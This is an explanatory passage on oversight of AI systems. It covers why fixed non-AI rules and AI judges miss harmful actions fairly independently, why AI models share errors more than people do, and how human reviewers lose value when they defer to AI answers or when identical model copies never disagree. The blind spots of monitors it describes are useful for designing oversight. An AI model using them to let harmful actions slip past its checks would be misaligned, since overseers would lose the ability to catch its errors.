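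A check that doesn't use AI, such as a pressure valve that opens at a fixed limit or a rule that blocks payments above a certain amount, avoids many of the shared causes of failure, including common training data. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that a set of fixed rules and an AI judge missed harmful actions almost independently, while two AI judges often missed the same ones. No attacker was adapting to the checks in that study, however. Fixed rules can't judge a situation their designers didn't foresee, so they work best as limits on what the AI may do.

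People also seem to make different mistakes than AI models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three AI forecasters had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave people and six leading models 85 visual puzzles, such as counting faces or shapes. Three people averaged 96%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 11%. Three people is a very small sample, and newer models may do better. Still, the gap shows that a problem can be hard for every model tested and easy for a person.

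Human backups lose much of this advantage if they see the AI's answer first and tend to accept it. They also can't check every decision, so the system has to choose which ones to send them. It could, for example, send those on which the models disagree. Five independent models that each err 5% of the time would disagree on about 23% of yes-or-no decisions, which could be too many for people to review. Five copies that always err together would never disagree, so nobody would review the 5% of decisions they all got wrong.
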